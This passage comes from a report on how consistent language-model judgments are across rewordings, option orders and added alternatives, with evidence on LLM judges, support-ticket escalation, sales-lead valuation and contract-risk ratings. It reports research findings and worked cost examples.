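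Averaged over the judges with steady enough repeats, rewording cost 18.1 percentage points of agreement when they scored a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. It cost 5.7 points when they decided whether a statement was factually correct, 4.5 when they picked the better of two chatbot replies, and 3.4 when they picked the more relevant of two passages. When the researchers allowed for models from the same company being similar, only the first two costs were clearly above 2 points, the level they had set as meaningful in practice. These are some of the individual results:

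| Judge | Coherence, same prompt | Coherence, reworded | Factual, same prompt | Factual, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.8% | 79.2% | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.6% | 73.6% | 99.0% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 90.2% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 90.4% | 83.2% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 97.4% | 64.4% | 99.4% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.2% | 72.0% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

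Repeating a prompt is not enough to test how steady a judge is. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave almost every summary the same coherence score when the identical prompt was repeated, but rewording the prompt changed about one score in five. Rewording seems to reduce agreement among DeepSeek V4 Pro's scores very little, but the model already gave different scores on a quarter of the identical coherence prompts, which leaves less agreement for rewording to remove. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the effect of rewording for a judge whose scores agree less than 90% of the time on repeated prompts.

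Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer than a yes-or-no question does. When the researchers merged the scores into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most changes were also only one point. A one-point change may be harmless in a report, but it matters if the company escalates every ticket that scores 4 or more. The smaller loss with merged scores also suggests that scoring a lead will be less steady than choosing between two leads, a comparison covered in the section on sales leads.

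Neither larger nor newer models were reliably steadier. Among three sizes of Qwen 3, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), the effect of rewording did not fall steadily with size on any task. Of the 16 judges with usable results on all four tasks, the steadiest under rewording, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the least steady, Llama 4 Scout, were both fairly recent.

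The software around a model can matter as much as the wording. The team reran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that lets a model carry out tasks. The harness sent the items in batches of fifty and gave no control over the temperature. On coherence, agreement on identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement across wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. On factual correctness, the same two figures fell only to 91.0% and 90.0%. A company that tests its prompt through the API and then runs it inside an agent could find its verdicts much less steady on the vaguer questions.

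This evidence has gaps too. The 25 judges include no OpenAI model. The researchers used a program to check that the paired instructions asked for the same set of answers in the same direction, but nobody independently rated whether they meant the same thing. They also withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which one factual question had its yes and no reversed, which inflated disagreement for every judge. Flip rates quoted from that version are unreliable.

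### Where recent models hold up

Some results from 2026 are much more reassuring. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen 3.5 on 100 moral scenarios. Ten situations appeared in two wordings each. Every model gave the same yes-or-no verdict on at least nine of the ten pairs, and Qwen 3.5 matched on all ten whether or not it reasoned first. Reasoning did not make the other models more consistent, and Claude and DeepSeek matched on all ten pairs when they answered at once but on nine when they reasoned.

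Moral questions involve weighing considerations, so they are closer to judgment calls than factual questions are. But with only ten pairs, a model that changed its verdict on a quarter of all such pairs would still match on all ten about 6% of the time. The pairs may also have included few close cases. All five models usually gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios in the full set, and disagreed mostly on the other 21. If the ten pairs were similar to the rest, only about two would have been contested.

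The order of options is another detail that should not affect a choice. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distill, Debate, Discover*, had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 compare research proposals and showed each pair in both orders. This reduces the effect of order on the final ranking but does not show how large that effect is. The models broadly agreed with each other and with two human researchers. The two models preferred opposite proposals in about 7% of comparisons, and a model and a human did so in 7% to 10%. In many of the other disagreements, one judge called a tie and the other preferred a proposal.

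Bellibatlu and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders. Their judges picked the first option about half the time (the median was 52% for passages and 50% for chatbot replies), so most had no strong general preference for either position. A judge can split its choices evenly and still change its choice on individual pairs when the order changes. Gemma 4 31B had the best result on chatbot replies, choosing the one people preferred in 89.2% of comparisons. A judge that changes its choice with the order gets one of the pair's two comparisons wrong, so Gemma did this on at most 22% of pairs. The true figure could be far lower. A salesperson comparing two leads can quickly check whether a model's choice depends on order by pasting them in both orders.

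### Why averages can hold when cases do not

Rewording can change many of a model's verdicts but barely affect how well it does overall. Subasic and colleagues compared their judges' verdicts with human ratings on three datasets, using a correlation where 1 is a perfect match. The original wordings scored 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49, and the best wordings scored 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49. Verdicts on individual items still often differed between these wordings.

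This is because changes in opposite directions offset each other, as they did in Gemini 2.5 Pro's repeat runs. In the earlier example of 100 tickets, each wording escalated 15, and ten of those were the same. Suppose the support manager would also have escalated 15: eight of the ten that both wordings escalated, two of the five that only the first did, two of the five that only the second did, and three that neither did. Each wording then agrees with the manager on 90 tickets, escalates five needlessly and misses five. The two wordings have identical scores, but whether ten of the tickets are escalated depends on which wording the team used.

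Changes in verdicts don't cancel out when the wording pushes most cases the same way, as reframing often does. When the prompt in the gain-loss study stated the chance of failure, about 92% of the recommendations that changed moved from yes to uncertain or from uncertain to no. The models also rated the risk higher on average. So a team that adopted a loss-framed question would probably see its weekly totals change.

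Average scores can also fail to show which of several similar options is best. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by their judged scores on 100 samples per task, under each of the five wordings. On factual questions, 43.3% of the rank positions changed between wordings. GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third, and Qwen 3.6 Plus from first to last. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. Each ranking used 100 judged answers, whereas a salesperson who asks once which lead is worth more has only one score for each lead.

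## How steady are decisions to escalate?

When a model escalates a ticket, the company pays for someone's time. Escalating makes sense when the chance that the model would get the ticket wrong, multiplied by the cost of the error, exceeds the cost of that time.

Suppose an error on a ticket costs $400 and escalating the ticket costs $20 of a person's time. The $20 is realistic, since *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) cites an average of $17.19 for an IT support ticket handled by phone. Escalating is cheaper when the chance of error is above 5%, so the model should act alone only if its confidence, meaning its estimated chance of being right, is at least 95%. At 96%, the expected cost of errors is $16, and the model should keep the ticket. A rewording that lowers its confidence by three points, to 93%, reverses the decision, because the expected cost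 rises to $28.

Reversals this close to the threshold cost little on average. Escalating the 96% ticket wastes $4, and keeping the 93% one wastes $8. Mistakes are expensive when the model's confidence is far from its actual accuracy. A model that is 96% confident but right only 80% of the time would keep tickets to save $20 of labour on each, when the expected cost of an error is $80 per ticket.

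The rule also assumes that the person is always right. If the person can be wrong, *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) sets the threshold at the person's accuracy minus the ratio of the two costs. When the manager is right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%, so the model should keep the 93% ticket after all.

### What happens when the prompt leaves out the costs

The support team's prompt contains none of these figures. With labour at $20, the confidence needed to act without escalating depends entirely on what an error costs:

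| Cost of an error | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| $40 | 50% |
| $100 | 80% |
| $400 | 95% |
| $900 (one month's fees from the customer) | 97.8% |
| $10,800 (a year's fees) | 99.8% |

A model with 90% confidence should keep the ticket in the first two rows and escalate it in the other three. Nothing in the ticket determines which row applies. The model still has to choose, so its choices imply some threshold, even if it never calculates one.

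*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured these implied thresholds in eight models. The study used records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved an application, whether people labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the person's decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a human.

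Each prompt also included a sentence about how predictable such cases were, for example that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 got their loans. The researchers varied this predictability to see how the escalation rate changed with the chance of being right. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined each model's threshold as the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. The last column below gives the error cost that would justify each threshold if labour cost $20.

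| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% | $43 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $45 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $105 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $133 |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% | $222 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $250 |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted escalation rate stays above 50% even when the prediction is certain to be right. Some of the actual curves rose and fell, so a straight line summarizes them only roughly. But the differences between models are large, and size does not explain them. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5 mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5 nano. A company that replaced one of these models with another could sharply change its escalation rate without changing the prompt.

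To estimate each model's confidence, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the sentence about predictability. If a model then escalated 40% of cases, they took its confidence to be the stated accuracy at which it had previously escalated 40%. Average confidence ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while the models' actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. GPT-5 mini looked well calibrated on average, with 80% confidence and 78% accuracy, but its confidence was up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

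This method infers a model's confidence from its behaviour rather than asking the model how sure it is (a later section covers whether models' answers to that question can be trusted). But it assumes that the model treats the accuracy given in the prompt as its own chance of being right.

The models' confidence was largely unrelated to their threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B was overconfident and still escalated most cases, so a company can't predict from a model's overconfidence whether it will escalate too rarely.

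### Does stating the costs help?

The researchers then told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the models should escalate when their chance of being right is below 75%. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
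| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs on its own had little or no effect on Qwen3.5-9B, but GPT-5 mini improved by 11 points, even though the paper's introduction says that this step alone has no effect. Both models did best with the costs and the extra reasoning together, but still made the wrong choice in 13% to 21% of cases.

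Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers showing how to read the accuracy from the prompt, calculate the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly at least 98.3% of the time on every task, including the film task, which it had not been trained on. It scored 100% on all four tasks when the researchers reworded the statement of costs.

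But the trained model relied on the accuracy figure in the prompt. When the researchers removed that figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Where an error cost four times as much as escalating, the score fell to between 48% and 68%. Support tickets don't come with a figure for how many similar tickets turned out to be harmless, so a company would first have to work that out from its own records.

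Telling a model which mistake does more harm may help, even without saying how much more. In *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 400 invented healthcare cases. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3.5-9B missed 48% of the cases it should have escalated. This fell to 32% when the prompt included a list of warning signs to check for and a statement that missed escalations do more harm than unnecessary ones. The test doesn't show which addition helped, and Llama 3.2 3B missed 90% with either prompt. The models often named the danger in their written reasons but then chose something milder than escalation. One author decided which actions were correct, and no clinicians reviewed them.

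A cost rule can also produce very steady but useless decisions. Gupta had four models sort 1,000 IT tickets into eight categories, each with two kinds of prompt. A wrong category cost five times as much as a person's time, so the rule sent a ticket to a person if the model's confidence was below 80%. After Gupta adjusted the models' confidence to match their accuracy on other tickets, seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt sent every ticket to a person, and the eighth sent all but 19. The most accurate combination was right 47.7% of the time, partly because the prompts did not define the categories. Small changes in confidence would rarely have altered these decisions, because the models were so far below the threshold.

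### A system that escalates real tickets

*TickIt* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that the Chinese technology company ByteDance introduced in August 2024 to escalate support tickets from customers of its cloud service. Whenever a customer's conversation with support continues, a language model rereads it, writes out its reasoning and assigns the ticket to a category such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss. For every category except "Others", the system alerts the responsible team unless an escalation about the same problem is already open. It has no explicit threshold based on costs, so how readily it escalates depends on how the model interprets the categories.

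By the end of December, TickIt had processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff rated 472 of these escalations and approved of about 81% of those. In a test on 160 rated tickets, 81.7% of the escalations made with the original prompt were right (precision), and it made 82.1% of the necessary escalations (recall). Training the model on staff feedback raised recall to 91.2% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.8%.

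These scores are less informative than they look. The test used only tickets that TickIt had already escalated, so it could not count serious tickets that the system had missed. If staff approved of 81% of the test tickets too, a program that escalated all of them would have had a precision of 0.81 and perfect recall.

With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as the ByteDance model that TickIt uses, but the two Qwen2.5 models missed more of the necessary escalations. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B, had a precision of 0.916 but a recall of only 0.352, meaning it missed about 65% of them. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because they had not adjusted the prompt for the Qwen models.

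Reading a ticket repeatedly also makes chance more likely to affect the outcome. If each reading had an independent 1% chance of a needless escalation, 15 readings would produce at least one 14% of the time. The real figure would be lower, since successive readings share most of their text. Liu and colleagues tested at temperature zero but did not measure how often repeated readings of an unchanged conversation gave different results.

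Many escalation errors came from how customers wrote. An exaggerated problem could be escalated needlessly, and a serious problem described blandly could fail to be escalated. Missing context also caused errors. "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may signal an emergency if the customer is renting graphics processors, but for a batch of offline data jobs it often means only that some retries failed.

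Some support staff asked to define their own ticket categories, which would mean changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues warn that varying the prompt might make the model's performance unstable, and recommend testing each change on past tickets. They did not measure this effect.

### The closest test of rewording

No published study appears to have measured how often a model reverses its decision on a business ticket when only the wording changes. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked five models and ten physicians whether patients could care for themselves at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The researchers rewrote some patient descriptions to sound more emotional or more uncertain, and changed or removed the patient's gender in others. These changes are closer to TickIt's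 problem of customers who exaggerate than to a team lead rewording the question.

GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view on 91.7% of decisions with the original descriptions, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the descriptions were more emotional, its accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 16. Each model's answer was a majority vote over three runs, which should have removed some of the random variation.

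A rewrite can accidentally change the medical facts, so the team repeated the comparison on only the cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. Averaged over all the rewrites, accuracy fell by 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Llama 3.3 70B and 1.3 for MedGemma-27B. The physicians' own accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but choosing cases this way was bound to make them look steady. The drops understate how many of the models' decisions changed, because some changes turned wrong answers into right ones. All five models are from 2025 or earlier.

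### Why labels are steadier than decisions

Models do much better when the task is to describe a message. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service chats on Alibaba's marketplace Taobao. They used a Qwen model to rate how upset and how urgent a customer's first message was, how the customer's mood changed, and how much effort the support worker made. Two trained assistants rated 500 chats for each measure without seeing the model's labels, then settled their disagreements. Kappa between their labels and the model's ranged from 0.82 for the customer's mood to 1.00 for urgency. Kappa was above 0.90 across ten runs of the same model, and above 0.80 between that model and a second Qwen model.

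Early versions of the prompt contained only general definitions, and the labels varied substantially. The researchers then wrote criteria that did not overlap, added examples with human ratings, and told the model to give a low score when there was little evidence. The assistants used the same criteria and examples, so high agreement shows that they and the model applied the rubric alike, but not that the rubric measures the right thing.

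A rubric like this puts most of the answer in the prompt. It gives "Why is it not ready yet? Too much trouble" as an example of moderate annoyance, so the model only has to match a new message to the nearest description. Deciding whether to escalate also requires knowing the costs, the company's policy and some idea of what the manager could do, and the message includes none of these. The decision also depends on a cutoff, so a one-point change in a label can reverse it.

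The escalations on Taobao came from separate monitoring software or from human supervisors acting on their own initiative, not from the labels. When the software handed over a chat because the customer was frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower (out of 5) than in similar chats that people had handled throughout. When supervisors stepped in before the software did, the gap was 0.52 points. The two groups of chats may have differed in other ways, but the researchers attribute much of the gap to timing, which a correct label for frustration does not determine.

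Labels that themselves require judgment are harder to assign. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no ratings of chatbot conversations by GPT-4.1 and by staff at the British bank NatWest. The model and staff agreed 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) found that models rated the severity of reported security flaws too high. No model recognised more than one of 25 low-severity reports, and the hardest types were those whose severity depended on context that the report left out.

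*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system in which the model can propose handing a conversation to a person, but fixed rules decide whether that happens. For the failed invoice export, a model could record that this is the third complaint, that a workaround exists and that the customer is considering alternatives. A rule could then escalate any third complaint within 60 days of a renewal. Rewording the case could still change the outcome by changing what the model records, but it could no longer change how heavily the workaround is weighed against the renewal.

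## How steady are estimates of what a sales lead is worth?

A salesperson with time for one call can ask a model which lead to call first, what score to give each lead, or how much each lead is worth in dollars. The answers often rank the same two leads differently, though they should agree if all three questions use the same standard.

Sometimes a model's judgments differ because the standard has changed. *Rethinking Sales Lead Scoring with LLM-Based Hierarchical Preference Ranking* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines lead scoring as ranking leads by how likely they are to buy. Suppose Lead A has a 20% chance of buying and Lead B has a 2% chance. Lead A should get the higher score, but it is worth $1,600 on average (20% of $8,000), while Lead B is worth $2,400 (2% of $120,000). A model that gives A the higher score and B the higher dollar value would be right both times.

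Prompt writers can avoid this ambiguity by asking for expected revenue every time. Changes in a model's ranking are harder to excuse when the prompt already gives each lead's chance of a sale and the amount.

### Choosing one option and pricing the other higher

Suppose one lead has an 80% chance of bringing in a $300 job, and another has a 20% chance of bringing in a $1,200 job. Each is worth $240 on average. A cautious company might prefer the first lead, and a bolder one might prefer the second. But a company that prefers the first should also want more money to give it up than to give up the second.

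People often break this rule by choosing the safer of two bets but putting a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called preference reversal. According to *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026), research on it began with Lichtenstein and Slovic in 1971, and Grether and Plott made it well known among economists in 1979.

A self-published experiment from 2026 looked for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5. Its author registered the plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards, but describes the paper as a work in progress. The experiment used 28 pairs of gambles, not real leads. Each pair set a likely small prize against a less likely but larger one, and no prize was above $33. In separate calls, each model said which gamble it preferred and what price it would accept for each. The experiment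 also included eight control pairs and ran every question ten times in each combination of three prompt formats and two reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

The measure of inconsistency uses two numbers. Let p be the share of runs in which the model chooses the safer option, and q the share in which it puts a higher price on that option, with ties split evenly. Then

inconsistency = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

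If a model chooses Lead A in 80% of runs but prices it higher in only 35%, its inconsistency is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. Some of this could come from pairing separate runs at random, since a model that tossed a coin for every answer would score 0.5. But the inconsistency can't fall below 0.45, the difference between the two rates, because even if every run that priced A higher were paired with a run that chose A, 45% of the pairs would still have A chosen and B priced higher.

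These are the averages for the four models in the main prompt format:

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that random pairing cannot explain | 34.2% | 27.1% |

The total of 48.4% is weak evidence by itself because coin tosses would give a similar figure. But coin tosses would produce both kinds of reversal equally often, and here one was about four times as common as the other. At the lowest setting, the models chose the safer gamble 29.4 percentage points more often than they priced it higher (38.9 minus 9.5). At the highest setting, the gap was still 20.1 points. This gap is better evidence than the minimum in the last row, because ten runs give only rough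 values of p and q, and chance differences between them push the minimum up.

Every model was more consistent at its highest reasoning setting, though a later section considers whether more reasoning reliably helps. All four models rarely contradicted themselves on the control pairs, where one gamble was clearly better than the other. They did so more often when they had to weigh a better chance against a bigger prize, as the salesperson must with Leads A and B.

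One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the dollar amounts, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the pattern from published accounts of the human experiments, or they may switch between several ways of answering, each internally consistent. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers some support for the last one. If a model followed a single ranking with random noise, and preferred A to B and B to C in at least half of runs each, it would prefer A to C at least as often as it preferred A to B or B to C, whichever was more frequent. Every model in that study broke this rule significantly on every dataset.

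The percentages may not apply to real leads. The gambles came with exact chances, but the salesperson's prompt gives none, so the model must estimate how often someone who attended a webinar later buys. That estimate could also change with the question, which would make valuations of real leads less consistent than those of the gambles. But the two leads may be much further apart in value than most of the gambles were, which would make a reversal less likely.

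### Two ways to ask for a price

Asking for a price in a different way can also change the answer. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models short descriptions of what a person wanted in a flight, an apartment or a hotel. In one prompt, they asked for the most the person would pay for an item. In another, they gave two offers with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the person to find the offers equally good.

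The two methods should agree. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $400, and up to $420 for one that costs $300. The first flight costs $100 less than the traveller would pay and the second costs $120 less, so the traveller should prefer the second until its price rises by $20. If the direct comparison gives a different figure, at least one of the answers is wrong for that traveller.

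Ford and colleagues ran each question 15 times and compared the averages, so more repetition would not remove the differences they found. Depending on the model, the methods differed by more than sampling error in 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons, but clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 12.5%. GPT-5.5 gave different amounts in 40 comparisons and reversed its preferred offer in one, while the counts for Claude Opus 4.8 were 41 and six.

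Reversals were much rarer than in the gambling experiment, but the two studies defined them differently. Both of Ford and colleagues' questions asked for a dollar amount, whereas the gambling experiment compared prices with choices. Ford and colleagues also counted a reversal only when the two averages were clearly on opposite sides of zero. Their results suggest that a model's order of preference may be steadier than its dollar figures. A steady order may be enough for deciding whom to call, but not for setting a budget or buying a list of leads.

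### Scoring leads separately or comparing them

Bellibatlu and colleagues' results suggest that a direct choice between Lead A and Lead B would change less under rewording than two separate scores would. Scores and choices can also disagree. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges from 2024 and earlier score chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons conflicted in 28% of pairs for GPT-4o, and in 23% to 37% for three Llama models. Many of these conflicts are not reversals, because Wang and colleagues also count cases where two answers get the same score but the judge prefers one. Two leads that both score 4 may be too close for a five-point scale to separate. But using a finer scale and averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, reduced GPT-4o's conflicts only to 23%, so the coarse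 scale explains only part of the problem.

When a model compares more than two leads in pairs, it may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which leaves no best lead to call. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) studied such circles in decisions about which homeless households should get services first and which emergency patients should be seen first. It used a score of 1 for no circles and 0 for as many as possible. Ten leads form 120 groups of three, of which at most 40 can be circles, so a model that produced 10 circles would score 0.75.

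A ranking without circles can still change from one run to the next. A model that shuffled the leads at random and answered every comparison according to that order would score a perfect 1, but its order would be new each time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also compared whole rankings between runs. Of the three models they tested, Llama produced the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed the least between runs, so a sales team that tested only one of these properties could pick the wrong model.

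*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency often matter least for the overall ranking, because the two options are nearly equal. If two leads are worth $2,400 and $2,500, calling the wrong one first costs little. But a pair can also look close because the model has too little information about it. If Lead B's chance of buying could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, it could be worth anywhere from $600 to $6,000, and a wrong choice could be expensive.

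### Adding an option that should not matter

If a salesperson prefers Lead A to Lead B, adding a hopeless Lead C to the list should not make B the better choice. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents* tested this on routing support tickets, handling technical alerts, moderating content, screening job applicants and approving purchases, but not on sales leads.

PrefGraph is an open-source package for analysing choices, and its documentation and package listing name no author or institution. The test used only GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, which also wrote the cases. Each task had 10 cases, each with five versions of the instructions. For each combination of case and instructions, the model chose from 15 menus of two or three actions, at a temperature of zero.

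The model's choices fitted a single ranking of the actions in 92% of combinations for alerts, 88% for support tickets and 74% for job applicants. For one job applicant, the model chose to arrange a phone interview rather than put the application on hold, but it chose the hold when automatic rejection was also an option. This resembles the compromise effect, which is people's tendency to favor the middle option.

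PrefGraph counted 15 such reversals for job applicants but only three for support tickets. Each task had 250 three-option menus, so the reversals counted for job applicants affected at most 6% of them. The true rate may be higher because, according to the documentation, only 150 of the 250 combinations across all tasks had enough data for analysis. PrefGraph calls the results a diagnostic demo, not a general benchmark.

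A much larger, preregistered test found the same kind of effect in Jev, the decision model discussed earlier. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had Jev sort bank customers' messages and news stories into categories. They first offered only the right category and the most tempting wrong one, then added a third. On the bank messages, adding the third category changed Jev's top choice in 5% to 6% of cases overall, and in 14% to 16% of those where both original categories had been plausible. Some of these changes came from ordinary variation between runs, but the shift in the odds was larger than that variation and appeared even when the added category received almost no probability.

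When the third option was a reworded copy of the wrong category, the top choice changed in 31% of the plausible cases, though some of these changes may only have been between the two names for that category. Listing a firm twice on a sales list might have a similar effect, but Rajput and colleagues did not test this.

When Jev answered a separate yes-or-no question about each category, its answers barely depended on the list, but it picked the right category 8.7 percentage points less often. Scoring each lead separately might likewise keep other leads from affecting its score, but lose the accuracy that comes from seeing them together.

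### Models trained on who bought

A company with enough sales records can train a model on what its earlier leads did. Two papers from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto describe such systems. In *asLLR*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 300,000 leads, each with 31 facts about the customer's behaviour and a record of the latest conversation with sales staff. About 1.45% of the leads ended in a purchase. The system takes its score directly from the model's internal values instead of having the model write one. This removes the variation caused by random word choice, but not the rounding differences between runs.

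On 40,000 later leads, the system reached an AUC of 0.808, compared with 0.792 for the best conventional model. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen buyer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-buyer. The paper's abstract gives 0.813, but that figure excludes leads without text, which the conventional models had to score.

HPRO, the system in Zhang and colleagues' paper, also learns from the steps before a purchase. Most leads never buy, but someone who took a test drive was probably closer to buying than someone who only answered the phone. HPRO therefore trains on pairs of leads and learns to give the more advanced one the higher score. It gives the more advanced lead a probability of

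1 / (1 + e^−(difference in scores − margin))

of ranking higher, and training adjusts the scores to raise this probability. The margin is 1.0 for a buyer paired with a lost lead, 0.5 for a lead with a test drive paired with one without, and 0.1 for a long phone call paired with a short one. A larger margin pushes the scores further apart.

Training on pairs made the most difference at the top of the list. In a dataset of 6.14 million leads, of which 1.33% bought, 25.8% of the leads that HPRO ranked in the top 0.1% became buyers, compared with 18.4% without that training. Across the whole list, AUC rose only from 0.749 to 0.758. Sales staff can follow up only a small fraction of leads, so the top of the list matters most to them.

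Both papers report a live test in one Chinese province in which staff using the new ranking converted 9.5% more leads than staff using a conventional one. Sun and colleagues' test lasted almost five months, and Zhang and colleagues' lasted 132 days. The research teams overlap and the results are identical, so this may be a single test reported twice. If so, it can't show whether HPRO leads to more car sales than asLLR. The 9.5% is a relative gain, so it would raise a conversion rate of 1.33%, for example, to about 1.46%.

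Outcome data show how often leads like these buy, which the salesperson's prompt does not. A general model has to guess what a webinar or a request for a quote indicates about a customer, whereas a trained model can learn this from the company's own customers, and its scores can be checked against later sales. But training requires many purchases. At a purchase rate of 1.45%, 300,000 leads contain only about 4,350, and a small firm may have a few dozen. The scores also estimate the chance of a sale, not its value. This may matter little for cars from one maker, which may be close in price, but the salesperson would still have to multiply each score by the deal's value, $8,000 or $120,000.

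Neither paper tested a general chatbot, so the 9.5% doesn't show how much better a trained model is than a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues argue that general models are poorly suited to this task because they produce text rather than comparable scores, but their experiments compare HPRO only with other trained or rule-based ranking systems.

The papers also don't test the effect of rewording. The system uses a fixed template, so staff can't reword the question, but the text about each customer can still vary. Sun and colleagues' records came from speech recognition that often got characters wrong, and the team also tried replacing long transcripts with summaries, which raised average AUC from 0.758 to 0.768. Neither team reports how much a lead's score changes when the same conversation is transcribed or summarised differently, or how often that changes which customer gets the call.

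## How steady are readings of contract exposure?

The manufacturer wants a one-word rating of low, medium or high. To give one, a model has to find the relevant clauses, interpret them, and estimate how likely a dispute is and how large the loss would be. A change at any of these steps can change the rating, even if the model never writes the steps out.

Suppose three deliveries fail and each failure costs the manufacturer $500,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the cap applies to each claim separately, the manufacturer can recover $1.2 million and loses $300,000. If the cap applies to all claims together, it recovers $400,000 and loses $1.1 million. The table shows these losses multiplied by two guesses at the chance of such a dispute in a given year. In this example, the company rates an expected loss below $50,000 as low and one above $150,000 as high.

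| How the cap applies | 5% chance of a dispute | 20% chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| To each claim separately | $15,000 (low) | $60,000 (medium) |
| To all claims together | $55,000 (medium) | $220,000 (high) |

The same contract can therefore get any of the three ratings, and the prompt doesn't include the chance of a dispute or the company's cutoffs. The size of the loss also determines whether the cap's meaning matters. If each failure cost $100,000, the manufacturer could recover the full $300,000 under either reading.

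Finding the cap may not be enough either, because another clause might bar claims for lost production. If lost production made up $450,000 of each $500,000 loss, the manufacturer could claim only $150,000 in total. It would have to bear the other $1.35 million under either reading of the cap.

### Why finding a clause is easier than interpreting it

A contract either contains a liability cap or it doesn't, so researchers can check a model's answer against the text. *ContractEval* (2025) tests 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk, measuring whether they find the right clause, how closely the text they return matches it, and how often they wrongly report that no related clause exists. The last error is the most dangerous for the manufacturer, because a model that misses the clause on lost production will underestimate the exposure. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) compares a small, specially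 trained model with leading general ones on 508 labelled items from 24 public contracts.

Both benchmarks mainly measure accuracy, not whether a model gives the same answer twice. The confidentiality agreements described earlier provide better evidence on consistency. Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed a label between runs on those agreements.

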